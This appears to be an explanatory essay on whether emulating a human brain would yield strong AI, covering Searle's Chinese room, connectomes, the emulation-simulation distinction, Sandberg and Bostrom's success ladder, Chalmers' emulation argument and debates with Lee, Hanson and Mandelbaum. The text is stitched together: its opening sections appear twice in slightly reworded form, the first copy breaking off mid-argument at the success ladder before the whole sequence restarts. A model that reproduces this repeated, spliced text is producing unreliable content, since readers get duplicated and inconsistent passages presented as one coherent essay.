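# Whole brain emulation and strong AI: whether copying a brain solves the problem, and whether one faculty is easier to copy than all

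## What strong AI and whole brain emulation mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making intelligent software by copying a brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap whose vocabulary the field still uses, describes scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. No research group has done this for a human brain. The approach is attractive for AI because copying biological intelligence might give us intelligent software without anyone necessarily understanding how the intelligence works (Sandberg, *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, 2013).

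Suppose one laboratory scans an accountant's entire brain and runs the copy on a computer that controls a robot body. The copy keeps the books as the accountant did, and with time it could retrain as a nurse, a translator, or anything else a person can learn to be. Another laboratory copies only the accountant's visual system, the parts of the brain that turn signals from the eyes into a recognisable scene. This copy can see but do nothing else, so it clearly falls short of human intelligence. It is open to dispute whether the whole-brain copy has human intelligence, as it seems to, and whether the visual copy would be much easier to make and arrive first because there is less to copy.

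### Two senses of "strong AI"

Forecasters and futurists use "strong AI" for a kind of machine, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil did in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), where he meant machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. He expected to achieve it by reverse-engineering the brain to learn its principles, rather than copying one brain whole. The more common name now is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and forecasters disagree about what qualifies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects eight definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Researchers surveying experts often ask about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A definition rooted in psychology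 requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. A stricter one requires a machine to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

Forecasts of strong AI depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on adoption across the economy.

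The choice of test matters for copied brains too. A faithful copy of an ordinary accountant would probably pass a test set at the level of a typical adult and fail one set at the level of the best expert in every field. It could pass the "most human professions" test only by learning, since no human practises most professions. A person can learn any of a very wide range of skills, and that ability is the most useful way to read "the general intelligence of a human". Strong AI, then, is a machine with that general intelligence, and the strong AI problem is how to build one.

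The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in a different sense. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he defined it as the thesis that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program thereby explains human thinking. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are a powerful tool for stating and testing theories of the mind, which he did not object to. His running example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a customer in a story got a burnt hamburger at a restaurant and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that the customer did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this. According to strong AI in Searle's sense, the program understands the story.

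Searle replied with the Chinese room argument. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols so well that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He would still not understand Chinese. He held that the same is true of any computer, even one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain.

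In the Chinese room argument, the room's answers are perfect, so the argument puts no limit on what a machine can do. A machine could do every job that humans do, and count as strong AI in the forecasters' sense, even if Searle's strong AI is false. It is safest to call the machine "strong AI" and the thesis "Searle's strong AI".

### What there is to copy

A neuron is a nerve cell. Branching fibres called dendrites bring signals from other neurons to its cell body, and a projection called the axon carries its own signals away. Most of these signals are brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which a neuron fires when it receives enough input from other neurons.

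A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much effect an arriving spike has on the receiving neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of synaptic strengths in a human brain at 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) or more.

The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice, using software and then human proofreaders. The procedure destroys the brain. Electron microscopy captures very little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts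 or how readily a neuron fires, and the connectome is a static wiring diagram that cannot run by itself.

Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change its own synapses and neurons, which is how it learns and forms memories. In potentiation, for example, a synapse responds more strongly after repeated stimulation. Brains also grow new connections and prune old ones. A model that copied all the wiring correctly but held it fixed would be a frozen emulation, which could react but not learn. A frozen copy of the accountant might manage some bookkeeping but could never retrain as a nurse.

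### Emulation and simulation

"Emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of another program or machine. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with simulation, and a footnote in their roadmap makes the contrast exact. Describe a system by its internal state *x* at time *t*, a rule *f* that turns the present state and the inputs *I* into the next state, and a rule *g* that reads an output *O* off the state:

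$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model of the system has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the system if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It is also an emulation if *F* is the same rule as *f* once we pair the model's states one for one with the original's. An emulation therefore matches the internal steps that produce the outputs as well as the outputs themselves.

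Suppose a calculator multiplies by repeated addition. A second device that looks up every answer in a stored table simulates the calculator. A third that also adds repeatedly, but on different hardware and in decimal instead of binary, emulates it. If someone enters a number that is missing from the table, the third device can still compute the answer, but the second can't.

Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the original no longer match. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise. An emulated person would then have to do something the original might well have done, but not exactly what the original would have done.

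An emulation also doesn't have to copy everything. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the way it processed them, but not the currents in its transistors. In Sandberg and Bostrom's working definition, an emulation has all the *relevant* properties of the original, while a simulation has only some. It is an open question which properties of a brain are relevant, and down to what level of biological detail.

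Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and give an example of why it matters in practice. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine the writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about recording everything a person experiences and does. They estimate that such a lifetime record would hold under 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, while the brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths distributed among 10<sup>22</sup> possible connections. On those figures, just listing which connections exist would take more than ten times as many bits as the record holds,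 unless the wiring has regularities that shorten the list.

Philosophers use the word "simulate" more broadly, which can cause confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the broader conclusion of Searle's argument as the claim that minds result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. In this sense, even a perfect emulation is "only" a simulation, because it runs on a computer.

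Developers make most of today's AI by training it, not by emulating anything. They use data such as text, images and recorded actions, and adjust a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good. Artificial neural networks get their name and basic design from simplified models of neurons, but their connection strengths come from training, not from a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues place typical networks at or near the "pure simulation" end of most of their scales, because these networks have one type of neuron and do not really model time. If this kind of training produces strong AI, developers will have solved the strong AI problem without copying a brain.

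### The ladder of success

How good does a copy have to be? Sandberg and Bostrom answer with a ladder of success criteria:

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for each object in the brain |
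| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning capacity |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some human job, and to win acceptance in it |
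| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are data, which Sandberg and Bostrom regard as important milestones but not as emulation proper. A level 3 model runs, but it may be able to fall asleep and wake up without being able to do anything useful.

Strong AI begins at level 4, because a copy with the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn has human general intelligence more or less by definition. It need not be a copy of a particular person, so strong AI does not require level 5, though that level matters a great deal to people who hope to survive as software.

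Of the levels, 6a is closest to the forecasters' definitions, because both are about jobs. But I would not rely on it alone.

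## What strong AI and whole brain emulation mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making intelligent software by copying a brain. The technical roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then using the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. No research group has done this for a human brain. The attraction for AI is that copying biological intelligence might produce intelligent software without anyone necessarily understanding how the intelligence works (Sandberg, *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, 2013).

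One laboratory might scan an accountant's entire brain and run the copy on a computer that controls a robot body. The copy could keep the books as the accountant did and, with time, learn any other job a person can, such as nursing or translation. Another laboratory might copy only the accountant's visual system, the parts of the brain that turn signals from the eyes into a recognisable scene. That copy could see but do nothing else. Three natural assumptions about these copies are open to challenge: that the whole-brain copy would have human intelligence, that the visual copy, which would not, would be much easier to make because there is less to copy, and that the visual copy would arrive first.

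### Two senses of "strong AI"

Forecasters and futurists use "strong AI" for a kind of machine, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil described in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Kurzweil expected to build it by reverse-engineering the brain to learn its principles, not by copying one entire brain. The more common name now is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and forecasters disagree about what counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects eight definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Expert surveys often ask about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A definition with roots in psychology requires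 the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. A stricter one requires a machine to match or beat the best human professionals at nearly every cognitive task.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on the economy adopting the machines.

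The choice of test matters for copied brains too. A faithful copy of an ordinary accountant would probably pass a test set at the level of a typical adult but fail one that required matching the best expert in every field. It could pass the "most human professions" test only by learning, since no human practises most professions. A person can learn any of a very wide range of skills, and this ability is the most useful way to read "the general intelligence of a human". Strong AI, then, is a machine with that general intelligence, and the strong AI problem is the problem of building one.

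The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program thereby explains human thinking. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are a powerful tool for stating and testing theories of the mind, to which he had no objection. His running example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a restaurant customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that the customer did not eat the hamburger, although the story never states this. A proponent of strong AI in Searle's sense would say that the program understands the story.

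Searle replied with the Chinese room thought experiment. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols so well that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese, and he held that the same is true of any computer that merely runs a program, even one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain.

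Searle grants that the answers coming out of the room are perfect, and his argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, which is what the forecasters ask about. So a machine could do every job that humans do, and count as strong AI in the forecasters' sense, even if Searle's strong AI were false. It is safest to call the machine "strong AI" and the thesis "Searle's strong AI".

### What there is to copy

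A neuron is a nerve cell. Branching fibres called dendrites bring signals from other neurons to its cell body, and a projection called the axon carries its own signals away. Most of these signals are brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which a neuron fires when it receives enough input.

A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and a spike that arrives at a stronger one has more effect on the receiving neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has at least a hundred trillion ($10^{14}$) synaptic strengths.

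The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice, first with software and then with human proofreaders. The procedure destroys the brain. Electron microscopy also captures very little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires, so a connectome alone cannot be run as an emulation.

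Plasticity is the process by which a brain learns and forms memories through changes in its synapses and neurons. In potentiation, for example, a synapse responds more strongly after repeated stimulation. Brains also grow new connections and prune old ones. A model that got all the wiring right but held it fixed would be a frozen emulation, able to react but unable to learn. A frozen copy of the accountant might manage some bookkeeping but could never retrain as a nurse.

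### Emulation and simulation

"Emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of another program or machine. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with simulation, and a footnote in their roadmap makes the contrast exact. Describe a system by its internal state $x$ at time $t$, a rule $f$ that turns the present state and the inputs $I$ into the next state, and a rule $g$ that reads an output $O$ off the state:

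$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model of the system has its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It is also an emulation if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-for-one relabelling of the states. A simulation matches the system's outputs, and an emulation also matches the internal steps that produce them.

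For example, a calculator that multiplies by repeated addition can be either simulated or emulated. A device that looks up every answer in a stored table simulates it. A device that also adds repeatedly, but on different hardware and in decimal instead of binary, emulates it. If someone enters a number that is missing from the table, only the second device can work out the answer.

Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model behaves differently from the original, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise. An emulated accountant would then only have to do something the original might well have done.

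An emulation can leave out some details of the original. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of the computer's memory and the way it processed them, but not the currents in its transistors. In Sandberg and Bostrom's working definition, an emulation has all the *relevant* properties of the original, while a simulation has only some of its properties. Which properties of a brain are relevant, and down to what level of biological detail, is still an open question.

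Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate its practical importance with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about recording everything a person experiences and does. They estimate that such a lifetime record would contain under $2 \times 10^{14}$ bits, while the brain has at least $10^{14}$ synaptic strengths distributed among $10^{22}$ possible connections. On those figures, just listing which connections exist would take more than ten times as many bits as the record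 holds, unless the wiring has regularities that shorten the list.

Philosophers use the word "simulate" more broadly, which can cause confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the broader conclusion of Searle's argument as the claim that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. In that usage, even a perfect emulation would count as only a simulation because it runs on a computer.

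Most AI today is built without emulating anything. Developers train it on data such as text and images, adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good. Artificial neural networks get their name and basic design from simplified models of neurons, but their connection strengths come from training, not from a brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues put typical networks at the "pure simulation" end of their scales for cell types and timing, because these networks have only one type of neuron and do not model time. If this kind of training produces strong AI, it will solve the problem without copying a brain.

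### The ladder of success

How good does a copy have to be? Sandberg and Bostrom answer with a ladder of success criteria:

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that combines the scan and the parts list, object by object |
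| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning capacity |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some human job, and to win acceptance in it |
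| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 consist of data. Sandberg and Bostrom regard them as important milestones but do not count them as successful emulation. Level 3 is a running model, but a model that can fall asleep and wake up may still be unable to do anything useful.

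Level 4 is the first level that counts as strong AI, because a copy with the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn has human general intelligence more or less by definition. The copy does not need to resemble any particular person, so strong AI does not require level 5, though that level matters a great deal to people who hope to survive as software.

Level 6a is the closest level to the forecasters' definitions, because both concern jobs. Taken alone it is a poor test, because it requires success in only one role, and a narrow program with no general intelligence could fill some roles. It also depends partly on acceptance by other people, so a very capable emulation could fail it for social reasons. Applied across many different jobs, though, it is a reasonable test of the ability that level 4 describes. Sandberg and Bostrom set levels 6a to 6c aside as poorly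 understood and hard to measure, and they think it unclear how far success at levels 4 and 5 would lead to success at these levels. For 6a the gap is probably small, because an emulation that behaves and learns like a human, and runs at a useful speed, should be able to hold a job.

Searle's objection applies around level 6b. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, emulation up to and including 6a does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas 6b depends on the assumption that the same mental state can arise in different physical materials. An employer could hire the emulated accountant while doubting that it experiences anything.

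### Copying part of a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom call emulations of subsystems or small volumes of the brain "partial brain emulations." They consider these useful in themselves but leave them off this ladder, which makes sense because the ladder measures how closely a model reproduces a whole brain. Even a flawless copy of the visual system would therefore never reach level 4.

A model can fall short of whole brain emulation by covering too little of the brain or by copying it too crudely. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, and they grade coverage separately from the accuracy of the wiring and of the individual neurons. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, but these simplify the neurons and so have little fidelity. A good partial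 emulation copies a smaller part of the brain accurately. It can be a genuine emulation by the footnote's formula, which applies to any system with inputs, internal states and outputs, such as a visual system.

A partial emulation also differs from a copied faculty. A faculty is a broad cognitive capacity such as vision, memory, language or reasoning, while a partial emulation is a copy of some region, circuit or mechanism. The second laboratory's plan works only if some identifiable part of the accountant's brain does the seeing and can go on doing it without the rest. A machine can have much or all of a faculty without copying any brain tissue. For example, ordinary image-recognition software can tell cats from dogs, and it was made without scanning a brain.

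## The argument that emulating a brain would produce strong AI

An emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning would count as strong AI more or less by definition. Whether anyone will ever build one is another matter. The best-known case that someone will is the emulation argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out as three premises and a conclusion:

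1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If we do, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, so his conclusion is about strong AI in the forecasters' sense. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately did not define it as anything that would prevent AI, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. If we turn out to be technically unable to emulate a brain, that does not count as a defeater, and the argument fails.

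### The brain as a machine

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is different. Even Searle counted brains as machines, and he wrote that only a machine could think.

Most people who disagree believe that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what it does. Chalmers is a milder kind of dualist about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that this happens, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

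One can also accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer could reproduce what it does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue for this view. The theorem implies that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. They thought that a human mathematician could see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind could not be running those rules. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician whose mind ran on them might be unable to know that they are.

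Penrose concluded that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can calculate. Chalmers answers that such a brain would still be a mechanical system, and that engineers might build an artificial system that used the same processes. His later paper *The Singularity: A Reply* gives much the same answer to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that human minds can do more than any ordinary computer. This answer preserves the conclusion that there will be AI of some kind, but if the brain does use such processes, software could not emulate it. Even a quantum computer would not help, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time.

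Sandberg and Bostrom therefore list computability as an assumption of their roadmap. They assume that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could compute the brain's activity, or that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour. The evidence favours this assumption. Estimates they cite suggest that delicate quantum states in neurons collapse within 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect normal neural activity. Supporters of quantum theories of mind reply that some unknown mechanism may protect these states, perhaps in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

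Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that if each of the roughly 10<sup>16</sup> microtubules in the brain's neurons stored a single quantum bit and they all worked together, an ordinary computer would need $2^{10^{16}}$ bits to emulate them, which is physically impossible. They argue that this number also counts against the theory that microtubules do quantum computation, because it is hard to see why an animal with so much computing power inside its cells would evolve a large brain that uses so much energy. They rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need quantum computation.

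They report a more common doubt, which is that brains are analogue, with quantities that vary smoothly, while computers are digital. A digital model can approximate a smooth quantity as finely as its builders like, though, and it only has to be finer than the brain's own noise. If the model stores a signal in $M$ bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is roughly

$$20 \log_{10}(2^M) \ \text{decibels},$$

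or about 6 decibels for each bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue typically vary by millivolts, against background noise of tens of microvolts. Ten bits would divide a five-millivolt signal into steps of about five microvolts, which is already smaller than the noise.

### Which details an emulation can omit

A computable brain could still be impossible to emulate in practice. Chalmers supports his second premise partly by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. This is true in principle, but a brain contains roughly 10<sup>26</sup> atoms, and programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating one second of brain activity would take 10<sup>41</sup> operations. A computer that performed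 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need about three quadrillion years.

Any practical emulation therefore depends on scale separation, the condition that we can predict behaviour at one physical scale without modelling the finer scales. Sandberg and Bostrom's example is a laser. Its atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field in very complicated ways, but the light forms patterns (modes) that grow and decay, and a physicist can simulate these accurately without simulating the atoms. Scale separation also lets an emulator of an old computer ignore the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because large and small eddies keep affecting each other, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without also simulating the small scale.

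Sandberg and Bostrom do not know whether the brain is more like the laser or the turbulent fluid, and they accept that if it has no suitable cut-off, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They suggest several places where a cut-off might exist. A simple model of how a synapse affects signals and changes in strength might replace its detailed chemistry. One level further down, a model might track the concentration of each chemical and ignore individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could ignore individual neurons and represent only small columns of them. In experiments, stimulating just one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which is a reason to model every neuron, though not every molecule.

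Small errors are the main danger in emulating a brain. In 2009, after IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, a post in The New Atlantis complained that they had left out almost everything below the level of the neuron without showing that it was irrelevant. According to the post, nobody could say whether errors at that level would cancel out like noise or add up to wildly different behaviour. A physicist replied in the comments that neurons are so noisy that exact biological accuracy cannot matter.

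The physicist is right about random errors smaller than the brain's own noise, but consistent errors are more dangerous. If a model's learning rule strengthens every synapse slightly too much, the errors all push in the same direction, and after years of learning the emulation could behave very differently from any healthy brain.

### Lee and Hanson on natural systems

The writer Timothy Lee gave a general reason to expect such errors, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Signal Mappers Decouple*. Engineers build a computer to a specification that states exactly which details of its operation matter, so a programmer who emulates the computer can safely ignore the rest. Lee argues that natural systems such as the brain have no specification, so anyone who models one has to guess which details matter. The guesses are never perfect, and in a model of an entire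 brain the inaccuracies would grow as they do in a long-range weather forecast.

A natural system can have scale separation. Nobody designed the solar system, yet astronomers predict the orbits of the planets without modelling the rock and gas inside them. The brain's lack of a specification therefore does little by itself to show that it lacks scale separation, and Lee needs another reason to think so.

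Hanson argues that evolution shaped brains to process signals, which requires a reliable relation between certain inputs and certain outputs. A brain's physical state can vary in vastly more ways than its signals can, and the brain would work badly if changes in temperature or a bump on the head easily altered those signals. Natural selection should therefore have favoured brains whose signals are well insulated, or "decoupled", from most of their other physical properties. Weather has no function, so it has been under no such pressure. On this view, the builders of an emulation need only identify the brain's signals and work out how each part turns inputs into outputs.

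Hanson's main example is the artificial ear, which replaces a biological signal processor without copying its physical detail. He adds that people still function fairly well after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to communicate. He asks only for machines that can replace human workers in most of the economy, and he thinks the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would be good enough.

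In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee accused Hanson of changing his position. In an earlier interview, Hanson had seemed to say that we could scan a brain and move it to a computer without understanding it. Now he wanted to identify the brain's signals, which takes a good deal of understanding. Lee argued that engineers could make artificial ears because they already knew how to turn sound into electrical signals, and that nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain. Hanson answered that his plan requires only decent models of each type of cell as a signal processor, and that neuroscientists already have pretty good ones for some types. That still requires some understanding of the brain, but much less than explaining how the cells together produce thought.

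Lee also argued that evolution does not select for products that are easy to compute. His example was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on its three-dimensional shape. Biologists knew the components and most of the rules, but computing the result remained extremely hard, and in 2011 he thought it unlikely that computers would predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. Within about a decade, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them.

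AlphaFold, however, learned from proteins whose shapes were already known and does not follow a protein through the steps of folding. It simulates folding rather than emulating it, so Lee could say that it does not refute his point about emulation. A better reply is that protein folding is the wrong kind of problem to compare with brain emulation. Folding is "NP-hard" when treated as a search for the best of a huge number of possible shapes, and in the hardest cases the search time can grow enormously as the protein gets longer. (Readers of Lee's post objected that typical cases may be much easier, which he accepted as an important caveat.) Emulating a brain involves no such search. The program works out each component's next state from its present state and its inputs, and if each component interacts with a limited number of others, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of components.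 The total may still be more than any computer can manage, depending on how much detail each component needs.

Hanson admits that he does not know how many signals there are, and that gap is the weak point of his argument. Signals in an evolved brain need not be confined to well-defined channels. If a hormone or a gas diffusing between cells carries useful information, natural selection can make it part of the brain's processing, and an emulation then has to include it.

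### Chemistry missing from the connectome

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum draws nearly the opposite lesson from drugs. A drug can put people to sleep, calm them or make them hallucinate, probably without changing any of the connections in the brain. In *Everything and More* (2022), he concludes that a connectome is not enough to reproduce a person's psychology, since the same wiring can support very different states of mind.

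Many of these drugs act on neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond to other signals. A neuromodulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, neuromodulators affect every neuron and every synapse. Hormones such as testosterone also influence behaviour. A wiring diagram shows neither neuromodulators nor hormones.

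Mandelbaum thinks this evidence leaves two options. Either mental states depend on functional organisation below the level of the neuron, a view he calls subneural functionalism, or the biological theory of consciousness is right and experience requires the particular biological machinery that we have. He thinks both are bad for emulation. The lower the relevant level, the more there is to scan and understand, and an emulation that had to copy the brain molecule by molecule would be out of reach for a very long time.

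His evidence is good against the claim that a connectome is sufficient, but Sandberg and Bostrom never relied on that. They think an emulation will very likely also need neuromodulators that nobody has discovered yet, and they expect adding these to be a minor problem because they should work much like the known ones. In Mandelbaum's terms, Sandberg and Bostrom are already subneural functionalists.

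The chemicals that Mandelbaum describes mostly act in large numbers, so an emulation may be able to track their concentrations and ignore individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of known chemical signalling molecules at about 200. They expect a model of the body's wider chemistry to include about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer. Tracking these levels takes little computation compared with simulating the brain's hundred trillion synapses. Finding out what each neuromodulator does to each type of cell is much harder, and Sandberg and Bostrom call it a sizeable challenge.

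Hanson and Mandelbaum can both be right about drugs. A brain tolerates moderate chemical disturbance, as Hanson argues, but it cannot function without the chemicals. People who lose most of the dopamine-producing cells in one small region of the brain develop Parkinson's disease and may struggle to start moving. An emulation that copied the wiring perfectly but left out dopamine would probably be unable to hold a job, even by Hanson's relaxed standard.

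The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised the related difficulty that neurons keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replies that an emulation can include the chemistry behind this plasticity, and that the extra detail makes the task larger without changing its nature. He would allow a century or more for it. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers answers, much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that a copy accurate to within the brain's ordinary fluctuations is enough.

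### A body and an environment

According to theories of embodied cognition, the body does part of the thinking, and moving about is a form of cognition. Supporters of the "extended mind", an idea Chalmers helped develop, go further and count objects such as a phone as parts of a person's mind. If either view is correct, even a perfect copy of the accountant's brain would leave out part of the accountant's mind.

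Mandelbaum is sceptical about emulation, but he considers this a small obstacle, because giving the copy senses, a way to move and objects to interact with would be far easier than copying an entire brain. Chalmers also says the builders could put the emulation in a robot body among other intelligent beings, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a body simulator that receives motor signals from the emulated brain, turns them into movements, and sends back the sensations a body would produce. The body can be robotic, or virtual in a simulated environment. Early emulations could run briefly with little sensation or movement, but people deprived of either seem to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, so a human emulation would soon need both.

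Some parts of the body, such as the spinal cord, are harder to replace with a generic substitute. The cord learns, and it holds some of the control people use to stand and step. An emulated brain with somebody else's spinal cord might be almost paralysed for months while the two adapted, like a patient recovering from a spinal injury. The easy solution is to scan the original cord too, which would add little work because it has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain.

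### Whether the emulation would be intelligent

Chalmers argues that a successful brain emulation would be AI because, by definition, it would reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour, and any system that does this is intelligent. A GreaterWrong entry on the emulation argument suggests that its most debated premise may be that either an emulation could be conscious or human intelligence does not depend on consciousness. Chalmers avoids this dispute by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave. He says that machines with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

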